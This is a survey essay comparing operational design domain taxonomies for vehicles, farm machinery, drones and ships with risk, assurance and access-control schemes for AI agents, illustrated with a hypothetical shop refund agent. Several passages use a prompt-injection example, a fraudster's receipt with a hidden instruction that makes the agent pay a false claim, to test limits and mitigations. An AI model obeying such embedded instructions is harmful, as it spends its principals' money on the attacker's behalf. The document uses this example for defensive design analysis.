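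Hedhli and Jouve (2022), in *Operational Design Domain*, a document from a French project on automated shuttles and delivery vehicles, use nearly the same six categories. However, comparing taxonomies by their headings alone would be misleading, because what a heading covers depends on the other headings. Hedhli and Jouve put roads and buildings under physical infrastructure, so their "scenery" contains only special zones, regions and geofenced areas, which are mostly places where particular rules apply. Their "operational constraints" are the vehicle's capabilities, such as speed, manoeuvres and dimensions, whereas Thorn and colleagues use that name for speed limits and traffic.

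Hedhli and Jouve wanted one vocabulary for the ODD, the real operating conditions and the test scenarios, so that developers could more easily prove that a route suits a vehicle. They mark which of the three each detailed attribute can describe. For example, a road's compass direction can describe a real route or a test. They do not consider it relevant to an ODD, but they link it to glare from a low sun, which is relevant. The shop could mark its own attributes in the same way, with the number of Polish emails per day describing its real inbox and the languages the agent can handle describing its ODD.

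#### Whether capabilities are conditions

One objection to a category for vehicle capabilities is that it confuses the machine with its surroundings. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that ISO's "ODD taxonomy" really classifies the operational domain, meaning the vehicle's surroundings in general. An ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its sensors or design change. If D₁ is the set of possible values of the first attribute, D₂ that of the second, and so on, the operational domain is the set of all combinations:

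OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD is a subset of these combinations, and a few statements can define it. In Shakeri's example, the road type is a motorway, pedestrians are absent and the speed is below 60 kilometres per hour. On this view, a vehicle's capabilities determine the ODD's boundary but are not conditions themselves.

The example does not quite fit Shakeri's definition of the operational domain as attributes of the physical surroundings, because a vehicle's permitted speed is not one of them. But speed is hard to leave out because the safe limit depends on other conditions, and the same is true of the refund agent's spending rate. The model version fits Shakeri's view better because it identifies the system that the ODD describes.

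#### A taxonomy for comparing products

ISO's level of detail makes it hard to compare vehicles quickly. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) starts from ISO's three categories and keeps the attributes that depend strongly on the vehicle's use or have a large effect on its technology. The remaining fields are country, road users, road types, environmental conditions and velocity, plus an open field for additional requirements. The taxonomy omits wind and temperature and has no separate field for connectivity.

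The whole ODD then fits on one line. "US | * | H+ | NR | v3 | none" describes a system for American highways, including construction sites, with any road users, by day or night, in dry or wet weather without frost, at less than 60 kilometres per hour. But "H+" assumes the vehicle can handle every surface, sign and lane marking usually found on such roads. A shop choosing between refund agents might find a similar line useful, for instance "UK | logged-in customers | database, email, payments | £500 an hour". A tester would also need to know which database schema and payment interface the line covers.

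### Ships, trains and farm machinery

Other industries have also adapted the ODD. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adapts it for railways. *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems* (2024) offers a risk-based definition for any domain, with a maritime case study, and considers regulation and user expectations alongside technology and environment.

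#### An envelope that includes the crew

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* summarises Rødseth and colleagues' "operational envelope" for ships, which starts from the ODD of automated driving and adds fallbacks and the capabilities of the ship's human operators. This is probably because people and automation share the work, so whether a ship can sail safely depends on both.

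An envelope for the refund agent would list the manager's capacity for reviews next to the state of the shop's services, so the shop would have to revise it whenever the staff rota changed.

#### A category for work that changes the surroundings

Unlike a car, which usually leaves the road unchanged, a plough alters the ground it works. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* therefore replaces scenery with an "operational context" made up of process and scenery. It keeps environment and dynamic objects as the other main categories, and adds a seventh layer, for processes, to the six-layer model.

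The process part uses condition-dependent variables, each with a starting value, one or more triggers and a final value. For example, the crop height changes from 70 to 20 centimetres when the crop meets the cutter bar. An ODD for a harvester can thus cover both the standing crop and the stubble the machine leaves.

Many software agents are more like harvesters than cars, because their job is to change resources. Suppose the shop asks an agent to move 10,000 orders from schema version 12 to version 13. Under the earlier test, the database might not count as scenery, because its structure will change during the assignment. A process entry solves this by naming version 12 as the start, the agent's migration step as the trigger and version 13 as the end. The ODD also has to cover the hours during the migration, when some orders use version 12, others use version 13, and staff may still be editing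 both.

The agricultural framework distinguishes scenery, which can be altered with a finite amount of effort, from environment, such as the weather, which cannot be altered with any reasonable effort. For the shop, this would make its own database part of the scenery and the courier's website, which it cannot alter, part of the environment. Grouping a website with the weather is odd, but it would help the shop remember that it can freeze its database and can only monitor the courier's website.

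This framework classifies dust that the machine raises as part of the environment, although one of its test scenarios puts dust in the object layer. Latency that an agent causes by its own requests is just as hard to classify.

System capabilities are an input to the agricultural ODD, not a category, so a machine's weaknesses appear as limits on its surroundings. In a worked example, the engineers suppose that the software might mistake a very tall person for a tree, so they exclude people two metres or taller. This exclusion would be accurate but hard to enforce, because a tractor that made this mistake would not detect that it had left its ODD. The shop would have the same problem if it excluded emails with hidden instructions. An exclusion protects people only if something other than the weak component can detect the excluded condition.

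### Natural and man-made surroundings

Drones fly over forests and coasts as well as roads, so taxonomies for cars leave out much of what drones encounter. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang faced this problem while developing a drone's perception system (*Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, 2024). They combined existing taxonomies, looked for common patterns and added their own engineering judgement. The resulting process covers land and air, and they plan to extend it to sea and space.

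The process first divides surroundings into natural and man-made, and then into seven classes:

| Class | Natural | Man-made |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic or changing | Birds, wind, tides, seasons | Cars, trains, traffic signals, cultural events |
| Static | Trees, rocks | Bridges, buildings, roads |
| Noise and interference | Dolphin clicks that disturb an underwater drone | Radio interference |
| Informational | No class | Satellite navigation |

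#### The traffic signal that changes class

Al-Shareefy and colleagues classify traffic signals as static in some places and dynamic in another. Their summary of road taxonomies lists them with bridges and buildings as static, permanent objects. In the general process, they are an example of dynamic or changing elements because they turn from red to green. In the final taxonomy for land and air, "signal lights" are again static objects, listed next to road signs.

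The cause is that the heading covers elements that are "dynamic or changing", but its definition covers only those that move or change position. A traffic signal therefore fits the heading but not the definition. Floods are also classified inconsistently. Flooded areas count as dynamic natural objects in the summary, but the final taxonomy lists floods and tsunamis under a heading that combines static elements with unexpected and non-cyclic changes.

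This is at least partly because "static" can mean staying in the same place or staying in the same state, and a traffic signal stays in place while its state changes. ISO avoids the ambiguity by considering only movement, and Scholtes and colleagues do so by putting the object and its state in separate layers. Either rule works if everyone applies it consistently.

The ambiguity is worse in software, where most resources, like traffic signals, stay in place while their state changes. One colleague might call the orders database static while another calls it changing. The shop could measure the ambiguity by asking two people to classify the same 50 elements separately. If they disagreed on ten, the definitions would need revising before anyone used them to check an ODD for gaps.

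#### What remains for software

The division between natural and man-made is useful for a drone but not for the refund agent, because every resource the agent uses is man-made and a storm affects it only by causing an outage.

The interference classes are more promising. Spam and irrelevant notices can distract an agent without being part of its task, and a heading for them would remind the shop to test with a cluttered inbox. However, interference and information differ only in their effect. A courier's newsletter is usually clutter, but it is information when it announces that tracking will be offline on Sunday. Any attempt to sort elements by function has the same weakness.

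### Which additions recur

The table shows where each scheme puts three subjects that fit awkwardly into a three-way split. It leaves out the schemes of Mendiboure and colleagues and of Rødseth and colleagues because the teleoperation paper does not describe the lower levels of either scheme.

| Scheme | Connectivity or digital information | Operating rules | The machine's own capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
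| ISO 34503 | Under environmental conditions | Zones, under scenery | Subject vehicle, under dynamic elements; internal aspects in an annex |
| Thorn and colleagues | Own category | Zones and operational constraints | Speed only |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Own layer | Signs and markings, in layer 1 | Excluded |
| Hedhli and Jouve | Own category | Zones and regions, under scenery | Own category |
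| Betz and colleagues | No field | Country | Velocity |
| *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* | Under environment | No separate category | Tractor and implement, under dynamic objects |
| Al-Shareefy and colleagues | Own class | Zones in the summary of road taxonomies, but no class in the general process | No class |

Connectivity or digital information is the addition that most often has its own heading, but these schemes are not independent of each other. The combined road taxonomy of Al-Shareefy and colleagues repeats the six headings of Thorn and colleagues almost word for word, and the agricultural layers come from the six-layer model. The reasons for each addition are therefore better evidence than how often it appears.

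Those reasons don't all apply equally well to software. Connectivity needs a heading in a car's ODD because many cars can drive without it. Most software agents need a connection, so the sixth layer's distinction between messages and facts is more useful for them.

Operating rules matter more for agents than for vehicles. But the schemes in the table mostly attach these rules to places, such as a school zone or a country, and none has a top-level category for approval.

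The machine's own capabilities matter for both vehicles and software agents, but an agent's can change much faster. A shuttle keeps its length and turning circle for years, so a list made at the design stage stays accurate, whereas a provider can replace an agent's model overnight.

The process category appears in only one of these schemes, but it may be the most useful addition for agents that modify data. The refund agent changes a few fields in each order, while a coding agent can spend a day rewriting a repository, and most of the files it reads in the afternoon may be ones it changed that morning.

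## Top-level categories proposed for AI systems and software

The headings for cars, drones and harvesters are all written for machines that move through a physical place. Researchers working on AI systems and software have proposed headings that don't require such a machine. Some of these cover subjects that vehicle taxonomies mostly omit, such as approval, privacy and memory.

Some authors extend the ODD well beyond vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies its definition to any AI-based system and even to a single machine-learning component, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) extends the ODD to all software and defines it as a set of pairs (u, c), where u is the utility that the system provides and c is the context in which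 it provides it. In one example, a small networked device handles 10 packets of data per second in up to −30 decibels of interference. The refund agent's ODD might pair 16 refunds an hour with a median latency of up to 2 seconds. This definition usefully ties conditions to performance, but it doesn't specify which conditions c should contain, and headings help whoever has to list them.

### Khlaaf's categories for risk assessment

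In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023, Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose chatbot for every possible use at once, so assessors should examine each intended use separately and describe its setting under five categories. Aviation regulators, for comparison, approve particular aircraft designs, not aircraft in general. Khlaaf takes the idea of an ODD and its layout of categories and subcategories from Thorn and colleagues, but replaces their headings.

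| Category | What it covers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 fields, such as health, law and finance | Commerce |
| Users and agents | People who use, own, train or supervise the system, and people whose data it uses | Customers, staff |
| Vector | Where harm can enter or spread: data, model, infrastructure, interfaces, deployment | Emails, tracking page, payment interface |
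| Protected characteristics | 19 traits, such as age, race, disability and language | Customer's language |
| Assets | Computing power, data, tools, money, staff and others | Refund money, customer records |

#### A hazard entry

Each hazard gets one row in a table, with a field for every category. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is someone using it on non-white skin. The category fields contain "human health", "end user", "training data", "race" and "data", and the possible effect is that the classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign. The risk score is 2B, where the number is the severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and the letter is the frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Assessors then propose a mitigation, score the hazard again, and repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

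An invented entry for the refund agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design |
| Hazard | The agent pays a false claim because a receipt contains a hidden instruction |
| Trigger | A fraudster emails the receipt |
| Application or domain | Commerce |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Input data |
| Protected characteristic | None |
| Assets | Money |
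| Possible effect | Loss of up to £100 per email |
| Risk score | 4B (minor, probable) |
| Mitigation | The harness pays only if the courier confirms the loss |
| Score afterwards | 4D (minor, remote) |

The protected characteristics can reveal a problem that ISO's headings would not. The shop's ODD admits only English messages, which makes the agent safer, but customers who write in Polish may wait longer for their money. An ODD writer considers only whether the agent can handle a language, but an assessor who finds language on Khlaaf's list has a reason to ask which customers the restriction disadvantages.

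#### Overlaps and missing limits

Khlaaf acknowledges that some subcategories overlap, such as "data", which appears under both vector and assets. She tells assessors to interpret each subcategory according to the category above it, so a customer's email belongs under vector if it carries an attack and under assets if someone might steal it. The overlap causes few problems because assessors fill in every field for every hazard instead of choosing one category.

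The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the subcategories and consider the hazards that arise when they interact. With 16 kinds of user, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, a single application has about 36,000 combinations. Nobody will review that many by hand, so in practice the categories serve as reminders of what to consider.

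The fields also contain labels such as "input data" rather than permitted values such as a maximum latency of 10 seconds, so a harness cannot check whether a situation is within limits. Even the risk score depends on judgement, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods outside the scope of her work. The shop could fill in the table before deployment to find out which limits it needs, but it would have to write those limits somewhere else.

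### A certified set of world states

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit that software can check while the agent works, and divides the checks into three layers. The user layer first compares the agent's plan with its instructions and with policy. The operational layer then checks the surroundings, and the functional layer controls the execution from moment to moment.

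The ODD belongs to the operational layer. If W is the set of all world states that the agent could reach, the ODD is a certified subset of it:

W_ODD ⊆ W

Software estimates the current state and checks whether it lies inside the subset. The same estimate must always produce the same result, so auditors can reproduce the result. If the state lies outside the subset, the software can block part of the plan, hand control to a person or bring the agent to a safe state.

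The running example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check that the residents have had enough to drink, and bring water if necessary. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the operational layer removes that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the operational design domain (ODD) if the robot stays below a speed limit.

#### The five dimensions

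World states have five dimensions. The examples in the right-hand column are proposals.

| Dimension | What Bensalem and colleagues include | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Geometry, obstacles, dynamics | Database schema, page layout, pop-ups |
| Perceptual | Sensor availability, visibility | Whether the agent can read the tracking page |
| Contextual | Time of day, occupancy, access restrictions | Working hours, simultaneous writers |
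| Governance | Authorisation regimes, policy zones | £100 limit, weekend ban on database changes |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy constraints | Whose requests count, who may see customer data |

Bensalem and colleagues attribute the physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions to ISO 34503. They add governance and social context themselves, because an institution may forbid something a robot can do, such as crossing a busy hospital corridor at certain hours. The attribution to ISO is loose, since their physical dimension appears to combine scenery with dynamic elements, and the availability of sensors is closer to the vehicle's internal aspects, which ISO leaves to an annex.

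The physical dimension is the hardest to translate to software, because a refund has no shape or momentum. Dropping it would leave the orders database and the tracking page without a heading. The shop could instead reinterpret geometry as the structure of resources, obstacles as pop-ups and log-in pages, and dynamics as the rate at which orders change. The dimension would then contain most of the agent's surroundings and mix resources with the people who edit them. Renaming it "resources" and moving the people to the social dimension would be clearer.

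Bensalem and colleagues treat each dimension as independently certifiable, but the dimensions may interact. Separate certification can fail for the refund agent, whose permitted spending rate is lower at night. Spending £500 an hour could pass a governance check and night work could pass a context check, even though the combination is unsafe. The dimensions therefore need conditional statements like ISO's.

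Some conditions are harder to estimate than others. The harness can measure latency, but it may need a second model to judge whether an email contains a hidden instruction. Using a second model creates a further problem, because a learned detector would itself require another ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* rules out neural-network detectors for its own method partly for this reason.

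#### The autonomy envelope

Being inside the ODD does not settle how freely the agent may act. Bensalem and colleagues therefore define a separate autonomy envelope for each estimated state ŵ:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest run before a checkpoint. The refund agent might have these envelopes:

| State inside the ODD | Autonomy (L) | Permitted actions (Π) | Longest run (H) |
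|---|---|---|---|
| Manager on duty | Pays without asking | Look up, email, pay | 1 hour |
| Night | Pays without asking | Look up, email, pay | 2 hours |
| By day, parcel status 45 to 60 minutes old | Drafts refunds for approval | Look up, email | 30 minutes |

The longest run, H, also limits losses, because the agent can spend at most its hourly rate multiplied by H between checkpoints. At £100 an hour, that is £500 by day and £200 at night. This limit holds only if the agent stops at each checkpoint, even when nobody is there to review its work.

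Separating the ODD from the envelope lets the shop restrict the agent without declaring the conditions unsafe. But the £100 refund limit could now belong to the governance dimension, the permitted actions, or the "caps", which are the numerical limits that each layer passes on. When caps differ, the lowest applies, so if policy allows £100 and the operational layer allows £50 at night, the agent can refund at most £50 at night. This is safe, but raising one cap may have no effect if another is lower.

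#### What the probabilities require

The architecture gives each layer a probability of keeping its guarantee: p_U for the user layer, p_O for the operational layer and p_F for the functional layer. Whether or not the failures are related,

Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If the shop estimated 99%, 98% and 99%, the agent would be safe in at least 96% of runs. A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one, since a 10% chance of leaving the ODD would limit the whole system to 90%.

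These probabilities are hard to estimate because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, which breaks the usual assumption of independent samples. The estimates also become outdated when a provider replaces the model. This is a position paper with illustrative numbers, so the five dimensions still need to be tested on a deployed agent.

Messages from other agents are a more immediate problem for the refund agent. The framework covers only a single agent, and its user layer verifies that an authorised person made the request but does not check whether other agents' messages are trustworthy. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a "provenance layer" that would trace each incoming instruction back to a verified person. The refund agent would need this layer from the start because it exchanges work with a second agent.

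### Problem frames and the agent's workplace

A different approach starts from requirements engineering, the study of what a system has to achieve. Around 2000, the software engineer Michael Jackson developed "problem frames", which focus on the world a program acts on rather than its code. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) adapts them to agents built on language models.

Jackson, in *Problem Analysis and Structure*, a paper for a summer school in August 2000, states the condition for a successful system as

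machine specification ∧ domain properties ⇒ requirement

The symbol ∧ means "and", and a domain is a distinct part of the world. Suppose the refund agent's specification is to pay whenever the courier lists a parcel as lost, and the requirement is that only customers with lost parcels receive money. The specification satisfies this requirement only if the courier's list is accurate, and that accuracy is a domain property. If the list is wrong, the agent can follow its specification and still pay the wrong people. An ODD can be understood as a record of the domain properties the developers relied on.

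#### Causal, biddable and lexical domains

Apart from the machine itself, Jackson distinguishes three types of domain. One is the causal domain, in which events cause other events. For example, switching on a lift's motor raises the lift, unless the motor has burned out. Similarly, a valid request to the shop's payment interface normally moves money but can fail.

A biddable domain consists of people, whom the designer can instruct but not compel. Their reliability varies: designers can usually assume that pilots will follow instructions, and can handle exceptions separately. They cannot expect users of a cash machine to read a manual, so they have to allow for everything those users could physically do. The shop's staff are more like pilots and its customers are more like cash machine users, which is another reason not to write "honest customers" into an ODD.

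A lexical domain consists of data, such as the orders database. Its rules define what counts as a valid item rather than what causes what. In Jackson's example, a "pair of integers" with only one integer is not a pair at all, rather than a broken pair. Likewise, an order missing columns that the schema requires is not an order the agent was designed to read.

These types can overlap. A lexical domain is also causal, since physical disks store its data, and Jackson calls the distinctions "subjective" because they depend on the problem. The orders database is lexical when an engineer checks whether a record has the right columns, and causal when the engineer checks whether a write succeeded. Classifying by problem suits software better than ISO's requirement to find the correct group, but two engineers may classify the same database differently and both be right.

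Jackson also says that a designer must treat a channel between two domains as a domain of its own if the channel adds delays, errors or noise that matter. The shop's network connection would then have its own entry, covering both its route and its quality.

He assumes that the machine is highly reliable and that only people take instructions. This no longer holds, because a customer can give the refund agent instructions by email. The machine is now partly biddable, and its designers do not control everyone who can instruct it.

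#### Context, interaction and verification

Park accepts that developers cannot fully control a model's reasoning and instead organizes the model's surroundings, or "workplace", into three domains. The context domain holds manuals, facts and memories of earlier tasks. The interaction domain contains the systems and people the agent deals with. The verification domain covers checking that an action had the intended result and that the right person accepts it.

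A separate heading for verification is the most distinctive part of this scheme. A successful call does not prove that the world has changed, so Park requires a "callback" to check the facts and a "confirm" step to check that the person got the result they wanted. In one of Park's two cases, a travel assistant books a trip, watches an inbox for the electronic tickets, and then asks the traveller to approve the itinerary. The refund agent's callback could be an entry in the payment records, and its confirmation could be the manager's approval. An ODD could permit only actions that have a callback, and a tester could check each one.

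The headings describe roles in the task, so one resource can appear under two of them. For example, the travel assistant's email system is both a system it interacts with and the channel it uses to verify bookings.

Park also narrows Jackson's lexical domains to static information, such as manuals and logs, which the agent consults but does not try to control. Jackson included documents that a program edits on request. Park's version excludes the data that many agents edit, so the orders database stops being lexical when someone asks the agent to change it.

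Park's written specification, the "Agentic Job Description", has five parts: mission, workplace, scope, operational context and evaluation method. Payment limits appear under scope, which describes the agent's authority, rather than workplace. The travel assistant may make temporary bookings and draft payments within company limits. In Park's other case, an agent that manages equipment may stop a machine in an emergency but needs approval to restart it or make the final payment for parts. For the shop, the £100 limit would go under scope and the tracking page under workplace, much like keeping an authorisation record separate from an ODD. However, the travel company's reimbursement rules also appear under operational context, because the agent has to read them.

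Park argues that an agent approaches its requirement as it repeatedly acts, checks the results and stores what it has learned. Park expresses this as a mathematical limit, which defines the goal but does not prove that every agent will reach it. If the courier wrongly records a parcel as delivered, the refund agent could pass its fact check, store the error and use it again. Both cases are design exercises, and Park is looking for partners to test the method in industry. The job description also has no standard way of expressing permitted values such as "up to 10 seconds".

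### The four headings of access control

Security engineers have a scheme that software already enforces. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, describe a method that decides each request from four kinds of information:

| Heading | Definition, shortened | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Person or software that makes the request | Refund agent on a tested model |
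| Object | Resource that needs protection | Live payment interface |
| Operation | What the subject wants to do | Pay £90 |
| Environment conditions | Situation in which the request occurs | 3 p.m., manager on duty |

A policy combines these attributes into a decision. In the guide's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view heart patients' records. A hospital can hire another nurse without changing the rule, because the rule refers to attributes rather than names. Older systems that granted access by role could need a new role for every special case, which Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". The shop's 160 permission zones would multiply similarly.

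The fourth heading resembles ISO's environmental conditions but has a stricter definition. A NIST glossary entry based on the guide defines *environment conditions* as dynamic factors that are independent of subject and object. ISO's residual clause has no such test. Under NIST's definition, a slow server at the courier is a property of one object, while congestion on the shop's own network is an environment condition. This distinction is close to the criterion of a shared cause. However, the guide does not apply its definition consistently, because one of its examples is a user's location, which depends on the user.

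Attributes can themselves have attributes. Hu and colleagues mention scores for how fresh a value is and how far the system can trust its source, and a policy may use these scores. The age of the parcel status therefore belongs with the resource it affects.

Another of the guide's principles is that software may make a request, but generally only on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation. When one agent calls another and the second agent asks for a refund, the shop has to know on whose authority that agent is acting.

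The method checks whether a request is permitted, not whether it is wise. Suppose a fraudster persuades the agent to refund £90. The agent has permission, the amount is below the limit and a manager is on duty, so the policy allows the payment. The fraudster's email was an object when the agent opened it, but it is not part of the payment request. Competence is also easy to overlook because none of the four headings mentions it, although the shop could add "tested in Polish" as an attribute of the agent.

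### Environments in earlier agent research

In the early 2000s, Odell, Parunak and colleagues argued in *Modeling Agents and their Environment* that an agent without an environment is useless because it can neither sense nor act. They advised designers to consider the environment's physical and communicational aspects. Their scheme also includes a social environment, in which agents coordinate with each other.

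For the refund agent, the physical environment would again have to mean resources and the rules by which they change. The communication environment would be its inbox, its network connection and its link to the second agent. The social environment would include the roles of customer, colleague and manager. This division separates messages from resources, as the sixth layer of the model for driving scenes does, but none of the three categories clearly covers weather-like conditions such as an outage at several services.

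The scheme was meant for designing systems, not for limiting where they operate, and researchers did not agree on what an environment was. *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems* (Weyns, Omicini and Odell, 2006) observed that the term was generally not well defined, although researchers usually used it to mean the communication infrastructure and resources outside the agents. The paper also found that developers often dealt with the environment's functions implicitly or case by case.

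Weyns and colleagues mention an advanced use called the "digital pheromone", a mark that an agent leaves in the environment and other agents react to later. It is named after the chemical trails of ants. If one agent writes "possible fraud" on an order and the refund agent finds the note an hour later, the note is both a resource and a message. The overlap between resources and messages was therefore already part of agent design two decades ago.

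### Eight hard items under six schemes

The next table places eight items under ISO's categories and those of the other schemes. An item has a place in a scheme if one of the headings covers the property that makes the item hard to classify, such as an email's power to direct the agent. The columns include Bensalem and colleagues' envelope, Park's scope and access control's policy, although these are separate from the operating conditions. The placements are the author's judgement, since most of these items do not appear in the schemes.

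| Item | ISO | Khlaaf | Bensalem and colleagues | Park | Access control | Odell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page whose state changes | Scenery | Vector | Physical | Interaction | Object | Physical |
| Email containing instructions | Scenery; dynamic | Vector | None | Interaction | None | Communication |
| Memory file | Scenery; dynamic | Vector; assets | None | Context | Subject; object | None |
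| Network connection | Environmental; scenery | Vector | Physical; perceptual | None | Object; environment | Communication |
| Refund limit | None | None | Governance; envelope | Scope; context | Policy | None |
| Test or live payments | None | None | None | None | Object | None |
| Supervisor | None | Users and agents | Contextual | Verification | Environment | Social |
| Published rate limit | Scenery | Vector | Contextual; governance | Context | Policy | Communication |
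| **Items with no place** | **3** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **3** |
| **Items with two places** | **3** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **0** |

Every scheme leaves at least one item without a place, and only the scheme of Odell and colleagues never puts an item in two places. The counts are too close to rank the schemes, because several cells are debatable. For example, if the shop counted its manager as a party, she would be a dynamic element, and the ISO scheme would have two gaps instead of three.

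The refund limit appears twice under Park's scheme, which is useful because the harness has to enforce the limit and the model has to be given it. The rate limit's two entries under Bensalem and colleagues' scheme cause more trouble. "Access restrictions" belong to context and "policy zones" belong to governance, and a writer has no clear reason to choose one over the other. A shop that adopted their dimensions would have to settle such cases in its own definitions.

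How a scheme classifies the memory file depends on where it draws the boundary of the agent. Park puts memories in the workplace, outside the machine, so they fall under one category. Bensalem and colleagues treat the model as a fixed black box and describe the world around it, so their scheme has no category for a file that changes how the agent behaves. In access control, the file can be an object while the agent writes to it, and its approved contents can be an attribute of the subject once the harness has loaded them.

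Only access control has a place to record whether payments are test or live. It allows any attribute on any object, so the shop can mark the payment interface "live" without inventing a heading. This also makes access control the least useful of the six as a checklist, because it does not specify which attributes to record.
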